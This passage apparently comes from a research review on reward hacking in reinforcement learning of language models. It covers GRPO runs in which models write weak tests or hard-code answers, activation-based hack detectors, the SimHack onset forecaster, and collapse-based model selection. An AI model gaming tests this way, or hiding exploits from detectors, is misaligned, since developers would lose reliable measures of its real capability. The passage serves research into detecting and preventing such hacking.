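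The return to hacking depended on how often honest solutions earned the reward. On easier problems, Phi kept solving honestly and never entered the third phase, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, still returned to hacking. Wu and Tang also varied the limit on how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update, from 50 down to 10, and successful hacking began sooner at lower limits.

GRPO's comparison within groups helps explain this. Suppose one rollout in a group of 16 passes the tests by hacking them. Its advantage is +3.87 if all the others fail, but only +1 if seven others solve the problem honestly. A working exploit is therefore reinforced almost four times as strongly on a problem the model can't solve as on one it solves about half the time.

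Hacking attempts declined after step 10 because training had discouraged a version of the exploit that earned no reward, but the loophole stayed open. Anyone who watched only the number of attempts might have concluded that training had corrected the problem. A decline in attempts is reassuring only if honest accuracy has risen enough to compete with the exploit, or if someone has closed the loophole. Developers should log failed attempts as well as successful ones, because in these runs the failed attempts revealed the loophole 15 to 25 steps before hacking began to earn reward. A detector built around the early attempts might miss the later ones, which used different code.

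Wu and Tang also looked for an internal signal. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences about everyday situations, with one sentence in each pair describing a shortcut and the other describing honest work. They used 60 of the pairs to find the average difference in the model's activations, then measured how far each rollout's activations pointed in this "shortcut" direction. A hacking rollout scored higher than a non-hacking one about 97% of the time. The score is therefore a good detector of current hacking, but its average rose together with the hacking rate over training, so it did not clearly give advance notice.

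### Forecasting when hacking takes over

A forecast could help developers choose safer settings before they spend computing time on a run. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 training runs to test whether such forecasts are possible. The runs used Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and 33 combinations of settings, and produced more than 19.3 million rollouts. In all but 20 runs, the models could gain reward by writing their own weak tests. In those 20, they could gain it by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the prompt.

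The researchers define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts are hacks. The hacking rate before training did not determine the onset. Models with a higher initial rate sometimes took much longer to reach onset, and runs from the same model reached it at very different steps when the order of problems, the learning rate or the number of rollouts changed. Even runs with identical settings differed, so the researchers predict a range of steps for the onset.

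Their simulator, SimHack, leaves out the language model and keeps only three probabilities for each problem: that a rollout is correct, is a hack, or is neither. It works as follows:

1. Sample many responses from the untrained model to estimate the three probabilities for every problem.
2. Pick the problems that the planned run would use at this step, and draw the planned number of imaginary rollouts for each.
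3. Give each imaginary rollout its reward and compare it with the others in its group, as GRPO does.
4. Use the results to adjust the probabilities of correct answers and hacks on all problems, including those not in the batch.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the planned run ends, and note when half of the rollouts are hacks.
6. Run the whole simulation 100 times to get a distribution of onsets.

Real runs are needed to learn how strongly a rewarded hack on one problem encourages hacking on the others. Let Δ be the change since the start of training in the logarithm of a behavior's probability relative to "neither". Leaving out a smoothing term, each step changes it by the rule

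new Δ = (1 + ηa) · Δ + ηb

where η follows the learning rate, and a and b depend on the imaginary rollouts. The first strengthens or weakens changes that have already happened, and the second adds new ones. For example, suppose a problem starts with 29% correct answers, 1% hacks and 70% neither. If only the hacking value changes, a Δ of 3 raises the share of hacks to 17%, and a Δ of 5 raises it to 60%.

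Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model, all with the same settings, and used it to predict the median onset in eight sets of runs of the larger one. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average, and their rank correlation with the actual onsets was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect ordering. For comparison, the researchers used five real runs with each group of settings to predict the other five. That gave an error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67, because five runs are a noisy sample.

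Both methods had an error of exactly zero for the settings with the lowest learning rate. When a run never reaches the onset of hacking, the researchers record its final step as the onset, so hacking probably did not take over in these runs. The simulator predicted this correctly, but its average error on the other seven sets of runs was 12.9%. With only eight sets in total, the rank correlation is also uncertain.

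The forecasts can help in choosing the order of training problems. Deng and colleagues simulated many orderings and chose four for real training. On average, hacking became dominant 96.6% later with these than with four standard orderings, and accuracy before the onset was slightly higher. Starting with easy problems made hacking start earlier. The researchers suggest that this is because it leaves the hard problems for later, when few legitimate solutions compete with the exploit. This explanation fits Wu and Tang's results.

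More rollouts per problem also led to earlier hacking. A larger group is more likely to contain a rare hack and gives a lone success a higher advantage. If no other rollout in a group of G succeeds, the average push toward a very rare exploit is proportional to √(G − 1), so going from 16 rollouts to 64 roughly doubles it.

The simulator takes less compute than trying every option, but how much less depends on how many options developers compare. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, compared with 49 for one run of the larger model. Step 1 used 1,024 responses to each of 992 problems. The total, about a million, is roughly as many as 20 runs of the larger model generate, although step 1 needs no weight updates. Once this is done, each further simulation takes almost no compute.

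SimHack also needs example runs in which a detector has already recognized the hacking, and it forecasts only for problems from the same collection. It can predict when a known exploit will spread under new settings, but if the larger model finds a kind of exploit absent from the example runs, SimHack has no data for predicting how fast it will spread.

### Using collapse to choose a model

He et al. deliberately collapse a model to predict how much it will gain from ordinary reinforcement learning. They train it with rewards from majority voting, which they found eventually fails on large problem sets, and record the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, which they call the Model Collapse Step. A model whose confident answers are usually right should take longer to collapse and should also learn more from correct rewards.

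In one comparison, rewards for Qwen2.5-1.5B were almost entirely wrong by step 200, while more than 80% of rewards stayed accurate throughout for a version fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, and its fine-tuned version lasted longer. In both families, the model that failed sooner had started with higher entropy. In the Ling Team's experiments with correct rewards, however, lower starting entropy went with earlier collapse, so starting entropy alone is a poor basis for choosing a model.

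He et al. then tested seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. Models that took longer to collapse when trained with majority voting generally improved more on the 2024 AIME when trained with correct answers. The step at which a model collapsed predicted this improvement better than the gap between its success rates with one attempt and with 256. Under settings chosen to speed up collapse, three models collapsed within 22 steps and the other four between steps 112 and 195. Much of the correlation may therefore come from the difference between these two groups, and seven models are too few to show how well the measure separates similar ones.

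The seven short runs needed about 1.19 billion tokens, 5.6 times fewer than the 6.66 billion needed for full training with correct answers. He and colleagues also list not needing correct answers as an advantage. Majority voting can train a model without them, but determining when fewer than 1% of the rewards are accurate requires comparing the rewards with correct answers. A small set of problems with trusted answers might be enough for that.
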